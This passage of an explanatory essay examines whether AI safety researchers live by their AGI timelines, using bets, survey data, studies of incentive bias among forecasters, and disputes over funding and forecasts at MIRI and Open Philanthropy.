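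Other people in the LessWrong discussion reported smaller changes. A programmer who had spent his twenties saving to retire early began spending more. One person got back together with a former partner, and another worried less about long-term health. A particle physicist was moving into AI alignment, partly because he didn't want himself and his friends to die. Some had changed very little, including one who put the odds of an acceptable outcome at 94% and saw little point in preparing for either result. Most of the people in the discussion did not work in AI safety, and people who have rearranged their lives are probably more likely to answer the question.

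CyrilB (2025) asked a similar question in *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* and got three replies, which mostly described carrying on as usual. A university teacher in Sweden saw a high risk of some great threat to humanity in the near future, but he was already spending his time on his family and a job he loved, so he would have had nothing to change even if he had been certain of the date.

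### Bets that have to be loans

The terms of a public bet specify exactly what each side believes, which seems to avoid these problems, but someone who bets on human extinction can't collect the winnings. Winning a bet on AGI is also no use if its arrival makes money worthless. The sceptic therefore has to pay first, and the believer repays a larger sum later if the world is still there, so the bet is a loan that the believer expects not to repay. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a small bet of this kind.

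Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, made a bet about AI doom with Vasco Grilo in 2024. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo, who put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, gave €10,000 to PauseAI up front. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or a charity of his choice, €20,000 adjusted for inflation.

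If Colbourn thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction by the deadline, his expected repayment is 0.5 × €20,000 = €10,000, equal to what PauseAI received. He said his median date for extinction was slightly after the deadline, so by this calculation he expected a small loss. Grilo's alternative was to invest the money at about 5% a year and donate it later. The bet was better than investing if Grilo expected to receive at least 60% of the repayment, and he expected 90%.

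Colbourn's willingness to sign does not show that he puts the chance of extinction by 2028 near 50%. As several commenters noticed, he could have borrowed the money instead, and a loan would have been cheaper. Doubling the sum over three and two-thirds years works out at about 21% a year on top of inflation, while Colbourn could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%. At that rate, a loan of €10,000 would have grown to roughly €14,200. He would have to repay either debt only if he survived, so the probability of extinction does not affect which was cheaper.

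Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was small and irregular, and that with a crypto loan the rate could rise and he could lose his collateral if the market fell. He also expected his investments to more than double by 2028 if humanity survived, which would make borrowing at 21% attractive even to someone with no fear of AI. He said his main motive was publicity, because he wanted to show that he was serious and to persuade others. The bet is therefore good evidence that he cares a great deal about stopping AI, but poor evidence of exactly how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

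Few people make such bets, even though some sceptics are willing to lend. Several offered to take the same side as Grilo, one of them for up to six figures, and Colbourn was prepared to bet up to $250,000. But repayment is hard to guarantee. A borrower who expects to be dead has little reason to keep the money safe, and Colbourn had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. The two sides could lock up the repayment with a third party, but anyone who has €20,000 to lock up can give €10,000 of it to PauseAI without betting. The lender therefore has to trust the borrower, and Colbourn offered his public reputation as assurance. Because they depend on trust, bets mostly happen between people in the same community, where they persuade few outsiders.

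Financial markets allow a similar test on a much larger scale. If savers expected AGI soon, whether they thought it would kill them or make them rich, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Chow and colleagues use the formula r = ρ + σg, where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance that they will die), g is economic growth and σ is the same dislike of uneven living standards as before. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would raise r from 3% to 31%. The 30-year rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so they concluded that either AGI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong. Critics reply that well-informed investors can't profit from being right if the money comes too late to be useful. Such investors would spend more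 instead, but it would take tens of millions of people doing the same to move interest rates, so the rates reflect what ordinary savers expect. Either way, the test doesn't show whether AI safety researchers act on their timelines, because a few thousand people could spend all their retirement savings without affecting the rate.

### What leaders would fund

People also give something up when they choose a job, but these choices are hard to interpret, because the urgent work that someone with short timelines might choose is often also well paid or interesting. People give up nothing by stating an opinion about where the field's money should go, but these opinions at least show whether their priorities fit their timelines.

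The best data come from the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders at an invitation-only summit on existential risk, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. The median date for AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Only 22% of respondents gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2030, but 73% gave it that chance by 2035. The survey's threshold for AGI was the automation of more than 90% of 2025 jobs, including manual work, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone.

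Survey respondents also said whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into addressing various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, slightly in favour of less effort, which is surprising for this audience. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Preventing people from using AI to seize power had the highest average, at +0.78.

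This pattern roughly matches Taylor and MacAskill's advice that work on preventing an AI takeover should aim at earlier dates than work on improving a future without a takeover. It also fits the survey, in which people who expected AGI sooner were slightly more inclined to think catastrophe likely (a correlation of −0.25 between the AGI date and the level of risk).

A critic who knew the event objected that its organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, sent them memos that promoted human takeover as a priority, and then reported the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that this cluster represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Another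 critic listed groups that any survey of the field should include, such as MIRI, the campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of the listed groups were decently represented. The survey's wording may also have confused people, since some seem to have asked for more of everything while others reallocated a fixed budget.

If the summit invited like-minded people, its median date of 2033 is a poor guide to the wider field. Selection could also explain why early and late forecasters disagreed about funding. People who expect AGI in 2032 and fear misaligned AI have an obvious reason to attend a summit on existential risk. Those who expect it in 2045 have less reason to attend, and the ones who do may come because of another concern, such as dictatorship. The two groups would then disagree about funding even if nobody had changed their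 priorities because of their timelines. To find out whether timelines change priorities, someone would have to ask the same people again after their timelines had moved.

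## How can pay and career prospects change what a forecaster believes?

Suppose a survey found that staff at frontier AI companies expect AGI five years sooner than university researchers do. Pay and career prospects could cause that gap in at least five ways, most of which don't involve anyone changing their mind.

Motivated reasoning changes minds, because people come to believe what suits their income or standing. Selection happens before people enter the field, because those who already expect AGI soon are keener to work in it. Employers may then hire and promote people who agree with them. Donors and customers may keep some organisations open and let others close, depending on what those organisations forecast. Some forecasters may also publish a date they don't believe.

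These mechanisms make different predictions about a researcher who leaves a university for an AI company.

| Mechanism | Does the researcher's belief change after the move? | Does their public forecast change? | What else should we see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Yes | Yes | People placed in different jobs at random come to disagree |
| Selection into a field | No | No | Future entrants already expect AGI sooner than other people do |
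| Selective hiring and promotion | No | No | Among equally able staff, those with welcome forecasts rise faster |
| Selective survival of organisations | No | No | Groups with unwelcome forecasts shrink or close |
| Deliberate misreporting | No | Yes | Public forecasts differ from private ones |

A change of belief after the move would not prove motivated reasoning, because a new employee may have seen an unreleased model that gives them good reason to expect AGI sooner. Nobody can yet check AGI forecasts against the outcome, so the best evidence on all five mechanisms comes from law, medicine and finance.

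### Taking a side changes sincere beliefs

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had students play the two sides in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Knowing which side they were on made the students less likely to settle. The researchers attributed this to each side interpreting the same facts in its own favour. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely the same results.

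The effect appears quickly. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 law students argued a real insider-trading case in groups of three, with the roles of government lawyer, defence lawyer and judge assigned at random. Afterwards they predicted, anonymously, how the Supreme Court would rule. More than half of those who had argued for the government thought it would win, compared with less than 20% of those who had argued against it. The judges fell in between. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some of them to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

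Because roles were assigned at random, neither selection nor better information can explain the gap. At least one group must have been wrong on average, but the experiment can't show which one, or whether both were. Likewise, a gap between AI company staff and academics wouldn't show which group was biased.

Perhaps the students were still arguing their case and didn't believe their own predictions. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this with 112 people who negotiated the sale of a company. Each buyer and each seller had an agent, who first published a valuation and then gave the experimenters a private one. The experimenters paid an extra $3 for private valuations close to those of a panel of experts, a useful sum when some agents were earning a flat $9. The private valuations were still biased, in line with the public ones, so the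 agents apparently believed them.

Professionals can be biased too. In another of the experiments, Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from large accounting firms five ambiguous sets of accounts. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor, even though no real client or fee was involved.

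In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) had people act as prosecutor or defence counsel, then asked them to predict the verdict after they had given up the role. Their predictions still favoured their former side, even though they expected a substantial payment for accuracy and no longer had any reason to favour it. "Motivated reasoning" may therefore not be quite the right name for this effect. Engel and Glöckner think that people build a coherent story around the side they are on, partly by playing down whatever doesn't fit. If AGI forecasters do the same, someone's timeline could change when they take a job and not change back when they leave. A former employee who has sold all their shares would then be less independent than they seem.

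Like these legal and accounting cases, AGI timelines involve ambiguous evidence and no quick correction. AI researchers also spend years in their roles, while the students spent minutes in theirs, which could make the effect stronger. But many AI researchers had thought about timelines long before they took their jobs, whereas the students had no opinion about the case before they were given a side. The sides are also less clear in AI. A safety researcher's job may be to argue that AI is dangerous, which is different from arguing that AGI will arrive soon, although people worry more easily about a danger that is close.

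Outside the laboratory, practising lawyers also make predictions that favour their own clients. But Spamann points out that lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so their predictions may have led them to the job.

### Early forecasters join the field

The same could be true of AI researchers, according to *Selection bias from optimistic experts* by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. ("Optimistic" here means expecting human-level AI early, whether or not it goes well.) People's timelines depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as temperament or their view of the history of technology. People who are optimistic for any of these reasons are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to specialise in AGI. Experts will therefore tend to give earlier dates than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge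 would.

Suppose 10,000 graduates know enough about AI to have a view, and half of them expect AGI before 2040. If 3% of that half join the field and only 1% of the other half do, the field gains 150 people who expect AGI before 2040 and 50 who don't. In a survey of the field, 75% would expect AGI before 2040, although no one has changed their mind. Among the graduates who stayed out, the figure is still 49.5%. This is why AI Impacts thinks most of the distortion is in the small group of experts and very little is in the much larger group who stayed out.

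AI Impacts compared public predictions from different groups and found that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher in other areas of AI. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than AGI researchers, and a mixed group of other people gave later dates than either kind of researcher, but both samples were small. Because most published predictions come from the two groups of researchers, AI Impacts concluded that published predictions overall are probably too early "by roughly decades".

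The data don't support so strong a conclusion. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, as AI Impacts acknowledges, so the two-decade gap is better treated as a rough upper limit on the difference in bias between those groups. The argument also applies only to forecasts based on personal judgement. Temperament matters less when someone extrapolates a published trend using a method others can repeat, although they still have to choose the trend.

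Specialists can make less accurate long-range economic forecasts than other experts. Morikawa (2020), in *How often do economic forecasters get it right?*, examined a survey from 2006 and 2007 in which 608 people, mostly academic economists, predicted Japan's growth over the next ten years. Their forecasts were too high by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points a year, even excluding the two years of the global financial crisis. Forecasts by specialists in macroeconomics or growth were about 0.2 points further off than the rest.

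Optimists may have been more likely to specialise in growth, but Morikawa suggests that the specialists were optimistic because they had seen more figures from high-growth years and more of the government's rosy projections. The survey can't show which explanation is right. It also covers only one decade in one country, so everyone's error came largely from the same disappointing growth. AGI forecasters have an even harder problem, because AGI will arrive at most once and they may wait decades to learn who was right.

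### Employers and funders choose among forecasts

Analysts at stockbrokers predict companies' earnings and soon learn whether they were right, so researchers can separate the rewards for accuracy from the rewards for optimism. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed the forecasts and job moves of about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move to a more prestigious firm. But among equally accurate analysts, those who often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

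Optimistic forecasts help a brokerage win business from companies issuing shares and encourage investors to trade. Accuracy had less effect on an analyst's career when their employer was managing the share issue of the company they covered, and also during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

Promotion can change the views at the top of a profession even if everyone in it says what they believe and never changes their mind. If optimists and pessimists start in equal numbers, and optimists are 1.9 times as likely to get each promotion, then 78% of the people at the top after two promotions will be optimists. Ambitious analysts may also notice what employers reward and adjust their forecasts, or gradually come to believe the forecasts that help their careers. Hong and Kubik had data on forecasts and jobs but not on private beliefs, so their results fit all three explanations.

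Ke and Yu (2006) found a link between biased forecasts and analysts' job security whether or not the brokerage had an investment bank. They think analysts flatter a company's managers to get private information. Researchers who evaluate frontier models also need the developers' cooperation, so AI safety researchers could face a similar temptation even at nonprofits that take no money from AI companies.

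Analysts' careers can also reward caution. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for straying from the consensus, even when equally accurate. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* presents evidence that some analysts deliberately forecast too low because this makes their errors more consistent. Investors can correct for an error that is always the same size, and analysts with consistent errors are less likely to be demoted.

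The finding about conformity probably carries over to AI safety better than the one about optimism. A brokerage earns fees when its analysts are optimistic, but a research nonprofit has no client who pays it in the same direct way for an early AGI date. (Whether donors have a similar effect is a separate question.) A nonprofit can't promote people for the accuracy of their AGI forecasts, because it won't know for years how accurate they are. Its managers have to judge the reasoning instead, and they may be more impressed by reasoning that leads to their own conclusions. That would push junior staff towards whatever date their senior colleagues favour, early or late.

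Funders can filter forecasts in the same way by deciding which organisations survive. There is little evidence about organisations themselves, but company-funded drug trials are a well-studied parallel. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (evidence the reviewers rated as moderate quality) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (rated as low quality). Standard checks of study methods did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies were better at concealing who was getting which treatment.

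*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that, across the psychiatric drugs it studied, a manufacturer's sponsorship made its product look 49% more effective. Companies might sponsor better drugs or test them against weaker rivals, so the paper compared trials of the same drugs against the same alternatives. For example, the manufacturer of the antidepressant Effexor funded 14 trials of it against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

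Most of that effect came from deciding which trials to publish. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, much of the gap disappeared. The gap was also smaller after leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes missing results easier to notice. A doctor who read only honest reports could therefore still have got the wrong idea about a drug.

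If funders kept funding only the forecasting groups whose dates they liked, the public could get a similarly distorted picture of AGI timelines even if every forecaster were sincere. The distortion would probably be milder, because a drug company can leave a trial unpublished, whereas anyone can post an AGI forecast online for free. Forecasters who lost funding would still have less time, staff and publicity. The distortion would also be harder to detect, because AGI forecasting has no equivalent of the trial registers that Oostrom used to look for missing trials.

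Cochrane also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies were less likely to agree with their own results. AGI forecasts can have the same problem. A forecaster can honestly calculate a broad distribution and then put its most exciting year in the headline.

### Publishing a forecast one doesn't believe

Economic forecasters often get paid for attracting attention as well as for being right. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, worked out what they should publish if they care about both. In their model, a forecaster who publishes the number x expects to earn

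w* − s(μ − x)² + bP × f(x)/n(x)

Here w* is basic pay and μ is the forecaster's honest estimate. The second term is the penalty for straying from that estimate, and s measures how much the employer cares about accuracy. The last term is the reward for publicity. The forecaster has a probability f(x) of being exactly right and winning publicity worth P, which is split among all n(x) forecasters who published the same number. The weight b measures how much of the publicity turns into pay.

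Forecasters who share the same beliefs will all publish their best estimate, μ, if only accuracy matters. If only publicity matters, they will spread out until no number offers a better chance of a prize than any other. Suppose 40 forecasters all believe that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. Twenty will publish 2%, ten will publish 1% and ten will publish 3%, so they will seem to disagree even though their beliefs are the same.

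Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of American growth that 129 organisations made between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who need publicity most, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Industrial corporations, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning, differed by an average of 0.37 points. The type of employer seemed to affect how far forecasts strayed from the consensus, explaining about 10% of the variation, but to have little effect on whether they were above or below it, explaining less than 1%.

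Ashiya (2009), in *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters*, found much the same in 26 years of forecasts by 53 Japanese institutions. Research institutes, which benefit most from publicity, made the most extreme forecasts. Trading companies, which forecast for their own use, stayed closest to the consensus for the coming year and were the most accurate. Ashiya also looked for forecasters who predicted whatever would suit their employers and found none. Banks, for example, should want strong growth, but their forecasts for the year ahead were slightly gloomier than those of other institutions.

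An earlier study of exchange rates did find wishful forecasts. Japanese exporters, who gain from a weak yen, expected a weaker yen than importers, who lose from one. A bias towards growth would be harder to detect by comparing industries, because almost every business wants growth.

This evidence doesn't prove that anyone published a number they didn't believe. Independent forecasters may be sincerely overconfident, and people with unusual views may be more likely to work independently. Laster and colleagues call their evidence for strategic behaviour indirect. A direct test would need private forecasts, like those that Moore and colleagues paid for.

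In the model, only people who turn out to be right get publicity, so even a publicity seeker has a reason to avoid very unlikely numbers. AGI forecasters get attention as soon as they publish, perhaps decades before anyone knows whether they were right. This removes f(x) from the formula, and the main deterrent to an extreme date is then the risk of losing credibility. But a very late date can attract attention too, so the pursuit of publicity should spread AGI forecasts in both directions, which doesn't explain why a whole field would lean early.

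Some AGI forecasters are more like an industrial corporation's economist, whose employer uses the forecasts to make decisions. When Cotra estimated timelines for Open Philanthropy, the organisation needed the answer to decide what to fund, so it had a good reason to want an accurate one.

### An incentive story for every conclusion

People can easily explain away any forecast by pointing to the forecaster's incentives. Safety researchers may exaggerate the danger because their jobs depend on it. AI developers may play it down because they want the public to admire their products, or exaggerate how close AGI is because they want investors. Critics could just as easily accuse people who study climate change or nuclear war. The accusation against safety researchers also assumes that they have few alternatives, but many of them have skills that could earn them more elsewhere.

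Even experts on a profession can guess wrong about the direction of a bias. Stock analysts' careers have rewarded forecasts that were too high, too low and too close to everyone else's. Growth forecasters had an obvious reason to please their employers, but two studies found no sign that they did. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that, surprisingly, animal experiments on these cholesterol drugs found larger benefits when they had no industry money, although the industry-sponsored papers were more likely to draw conclusions in the drug's favour (18 out of 19, against 21 out of 28). The reason may be that a company wants reliable results from animals before it pays for expensive human trials, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain afterwards.

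Incentives can still matter despite this objection, since Spamann and Oostrom both measured large effects. They could measure them because they compared situations that differed in little except the incentive, such as students arguing opposite sides of the same case, or different companies testing the same drugs. A testable claim about how incentives bias AGI timelines needs a similar comparison, and it has to specify the mechanism and the direction of the bias before anyone looks at the data.

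If working at a frontier AI company makes people expect AGI sooner, recruits' forecasts should move earlier after they join, and by more than those of similar people who turned down the job but have seen the same evidence. If the recruits already expected AGI that early when they applied and haven't changed their minds since, the claim is wrong and selection is a better explanation. If their public forecasts move but their private ones don't, they are misreporting. Their forecasts might also move later, perhaps because people who help to build AGI would rather not believe that it is imminent. If proponents of the original claim would count that as support too, no evidence could refute their claim.

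## Does AI safety funding sustain exaggerated claims that AGI is near?

Critics of AI safety say that funding leads the field to predict dates for AGI that are too early, because donors give more when AGI seems close. Selective funding or motivated reasoning would be enough to cause this, without anyone lying.

The best-known version of this accusation is *The AI Timelines Scam*, a 2019 essay by Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher. Taylor argued that predictions that AGI is near raise money, that secrecy protects the reasons for them from scrutiny, and that AI researchers pressure people who disagree.

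### Money, secrecy and critics

Taylor's first example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project won €1.3 billion from the European Union but did not come close to that goal. Another example was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which spent about $400 million between 1982 and 1992 on a failed attempt to build AI and made other countries afraid of falling behind. Taylor compared this fear to the belief in a "missile gap", an imaginary Soviet lead, which had helped persuade Ellsberg to turn down a pension.

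Taylor was right that predicting early dates can raise money. Governments paid for both projects to build AI, so the examples don't directly concern safety donors. But safety donors also respond to early dates. Coefficient Giving, for example, cites shorter timelines as one reason it recently increased its spending.

One commenter replied that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, while many of those Taylor criticised were AI professors. The professors mostly gave later dates. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the technique behind today's AI models), and Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind, had said that AGI was nowhere close. Hassabis's statement does not fit Taylor's argument well, because he had an obvious commercial reason to say that AGI was near. However, another commenter pointed out that nonprofits have incentives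 too, since think tanks sell advice and more people want advice about a technology that is powerful and dangerous.

Taylor described an AI organisation that said AGI would probably come within 20 years but would not reveal many of its reasons, because they might help someone build it sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it.

Several readers defended the secrecy. Someone who thinks AGI is close because two particular techniques would work well together can't explain why without telling AI developers which techniques to combine. One reader compared the secrecy to physicists keeping quiet about whether an atomic bomb was possible. Another suggested a compromise in which forecasters publish their probabilities and say how much of their confidence rests on reasons they can't share.

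Forecasters may have these good reasons to withhold their arguments, but outsiders still have no grounds to believe the forecast. Taylor's objection still applies to anyone who asks the public to trust undisclosed arguments, but much less to forecasters such as Cotra, or Lifland and colleagues, who have published their methods and numbers.

The evidence for social pressure is mixed. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI techniques of the day were inadequate, other researchers shunned him. Taylor's modern example was Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning. In 2018 Marcus shared an article in which a pioneer of deep learning seemed to agree with him, and the response was mostly hostile.

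Zachary Lipton, one of the professors Taylor quoted, replied that he was much more sceptical about AGI than Marcus, who sometimes spoke optimistically about it arriving fairly soon. Other readers thought Marcus's critics objected mainly to his claiming credit for ideas that other people already held. The critics may have treated him unfairly, but they probably weren't punishing him for doubting that AGI was near, since some of them doubted it more than he did.

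Readers objected most to the word "scam". One said that Taylor seemed to accuse people of fraud while presenting evidence only of unconscious bias, which affects everyone. Taylor answered that the financier Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme whether or not he was conscious of lying. Investors would have been harmed either way, but the difference matters for fixing the problem. Paying for honest forecasts could correct lying but not bias, because a biased person does not have a more accurate forecast to give.

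### MIRI's payroll

A more personal version of the accusation concerns MIRI, whose leaders warn that superintelligent AI is likely to wipe out humanity. In an online argument, someone said it was hard to trust the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, because of their business interests. A commenter then wrote that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that both would probably lose their jobs if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low. The commenter wanted to show how easily anyone could make the same charge against the other side, and did not claim that money explained Yudkowsky's and Soares's views.

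The salary figures are about right. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's 2024 pay as $599,970. Several other senior people received between about $220,000 and $242,000, which fits the figure for Soares. According to Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which compiles MIRI's tax filings, Yudkowsky earned $103,120 in 2014 and $188,233 in 2022, before his pay tripled to $573,477 in 2023. He earned nearly as much in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous nine years.

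Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for about two decades before that rise, so the high salary can't have produced his belief, though it could still make the belief harder to give up.

The commenter also assumed that MIRI would lose its funding if its leaders changed their minds. But MIRI was already receiving little in 2024, when it took in $595,907 in contributions, slightly less than Yudkowsky's pay. It spent $6.5 million that year and covered most of the difference from its reserves. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show $2.3 million in contributions and grants, $7.7 million in expenses, and year-end net assets of $12.4 million, enough for about 19 months with no income. So a change of mind would not have stopped the salaries immediately, but the reserves came largely from donors who presumably shared MIRI's fears, and those donors might not have replaced the money as it ran out.

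The accounts also don't suggest that alarm reliably brings in money. MIRI's contributions fell by half between 2023 and 2024, while public interest in AI was high. This may be because it hardly asked for donations, spending only $22,430 on fundraising in 2024. In 2025 it moved towards warning the public, and its spending on outreach rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million while research fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million. Book sales brought in $378,000, only a little more than it spent on advertising. MIRI can still attract large gifts, though. In 2026 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor joined the list of donors who have given at least $500,000, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*.

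Several people replied that Yudkowsky and Soares could earn as much elsewhere. Soares used to be a software engineer at Microsoft and Google. One commenter put the starting salary for a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies severe risks, at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in equity. Another objected that such salaries are far higher than those in most academic or charitable research, and that only people who would probably get a job at an AI company are giving them up. This objection is fair for the field as a whole, because a safety researcher whose skills are worth little outside the field has more to lose from a change of mind than Soares does.

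Yudkowsky responded to the accusation by saying that someone had given him cryptocurrency, separately from his MIRI salary, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He also said that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for an attempt to build advanced AI as fast as possible, that the AI might first need to be made safe. In the early 2020s he announced that technical safety research would probably not succeed in time, and MIRI shifted towards warning the world.

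The 2001 change is better evidence of independence, because MIRI risked losing the donor it depended on. But MIRI became more worried about AI both times, so neither change shows what its donors would do if it became less worried.

A co-founder of Mechanize, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about almost everything related to AI risk, also thought the case against him was very weak, and believed that social circles influence people's views much more than money does. If so, raising or lowering salaries would have little effect on when the field expects AGI, and a researcher who left a safety job but kept the same friends would probably keep the same timeline.

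This argument is about how dangerous AGI would be, not when it will arrive. MIRI could expect AGI twenty years later than it does now and still say that AGI would probably kill everyone.

### Does the case for safety work need an early date?

Other critics attack the dates directly. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of an article for MIT Technology Review, describes the mood in late 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the Trump administration's "AI czar", said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor and White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Some people who work on AI ethics also call AGI a scam, but because they think it distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who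 writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has traced the donations behind groups that warn of human extinction.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Obsolete that the case for safety "isn't about imminence". He had made much the same point years earlier, when he and a co-author defended the philosopher Nick Bostrom against a critic who cited a survey of AI researchers. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that Bostrom's book on superintelligence explicitly did not assume that a breakthrough was close. Bostrom argued that such AI could be disastrous and that preparing for it might take a long time. Helen Toner similarly told Obsolete that many people should be working on the problem even if AGI could arrive at any time in the next 30 years.

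Russell's reply counters the view that a late date for AGI would refute the whole case for AI safety, but it is a weaker answer to the accusation about money. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he would have given AI a lower priority if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible. A donor could accept Russell's argument in full and still see no need to spend a billion dollars in a single year, so organisations that want that money benefit from forecasts of an early date.

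### Who expected AGI sooner, donors or grantees?

Funding could make the field's AGI forecasts too early in two ways. Donors who already expect AGI soon might prefer to fund people who agree with them, or grantees might exaggerate how close AGI is in order to frighten donors who expect it later.

Until recently, the largest AI safety donor did not assume that AGI was near. Open Philanthropy probably had most of the field's money in 2020, when it asked Cotra for a forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2052, and Astral Codex Ten notes that her report put the chance of its arrival by 2100 at slightly less than 80%. Yudkowsky rejected her method and expected AI sooner. He had once offered Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Open Philanthropy was nevertheless one of the largest donors to MIRI, which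 Yudkowsky co-founded.

The difference seems to have been common, though the evidence here is one researcher's impression rather than a survey. A few years later, this researcher reported the "deeply concerning" impression that Open Philanthropy and the average funder had timelines two to three times as long as the median safety researcher's. The researcher suspected that funders knew about the gap but dismissed it, on the grounds that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI safety.

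If grantees did give earlier dates than their donors, the donors were not simply paying for dates they already believed. But grantees who exaggerated to frighten a donor would also have given earlier dates. To rule that out, we would have to know what they said in private.

Some of the disagreement was about technical questions, which people can debate without discussing anyone's salary. Kokotajlo, who expected AGI much sooner than Cotra did, spent months trying different settings in Cotra's spreadsheet. He found that the biggest cause of their disagreement was their different estimates of the computing power needed to train AGI.

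### The funder's forecast was too slow

John Crox has since compared Cotra's forecast and a later version by Tom Davidson with data for 2020 to 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Both forecasts were fairly accurate about the growth in spending on AI and the fall in the price of computing. But they underestimated how much better algorithms would improve training efficiency, putting the gain at about 30% a year when it was actually about 200%.

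As a result, they expected "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. After five years at those rates, the real figure would be about 230 times the predicted one. Astral Codex Ten puts the distance to AGI, as measured in 2020, at roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years to cover at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

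Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The estimate came mainly from one paper about image recognition. Cotra then assumed that progress would be slower for transformative AI, because researchers could not measure their progress towards it directly. Nothing suggests that a wish to please Open Philanthropy influenced the estimate. If the critics are right that funders reward early dates, such a wish should have pushed the error in the other direction.

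Astral Codex Ten's conclusion that Cotra's median was about twenty years too late goes too far. AGI has not arrived, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still give it even odds of arriving by the late 2050s, although their definition differs from Cotra's. Cotra's error about the rate of progress is much clearer, and doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

The blog also lists common accusations against AI forecasters. Some critics say forecasters put AGI too far in the future for anyone to check, and others say they bring it forward because they hope it will let them live forever, but both can't be true of the same date. Cotra's forecast was useful because others could find and correct its mistake, whatever her motives were.

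### Did the dates follow the money?

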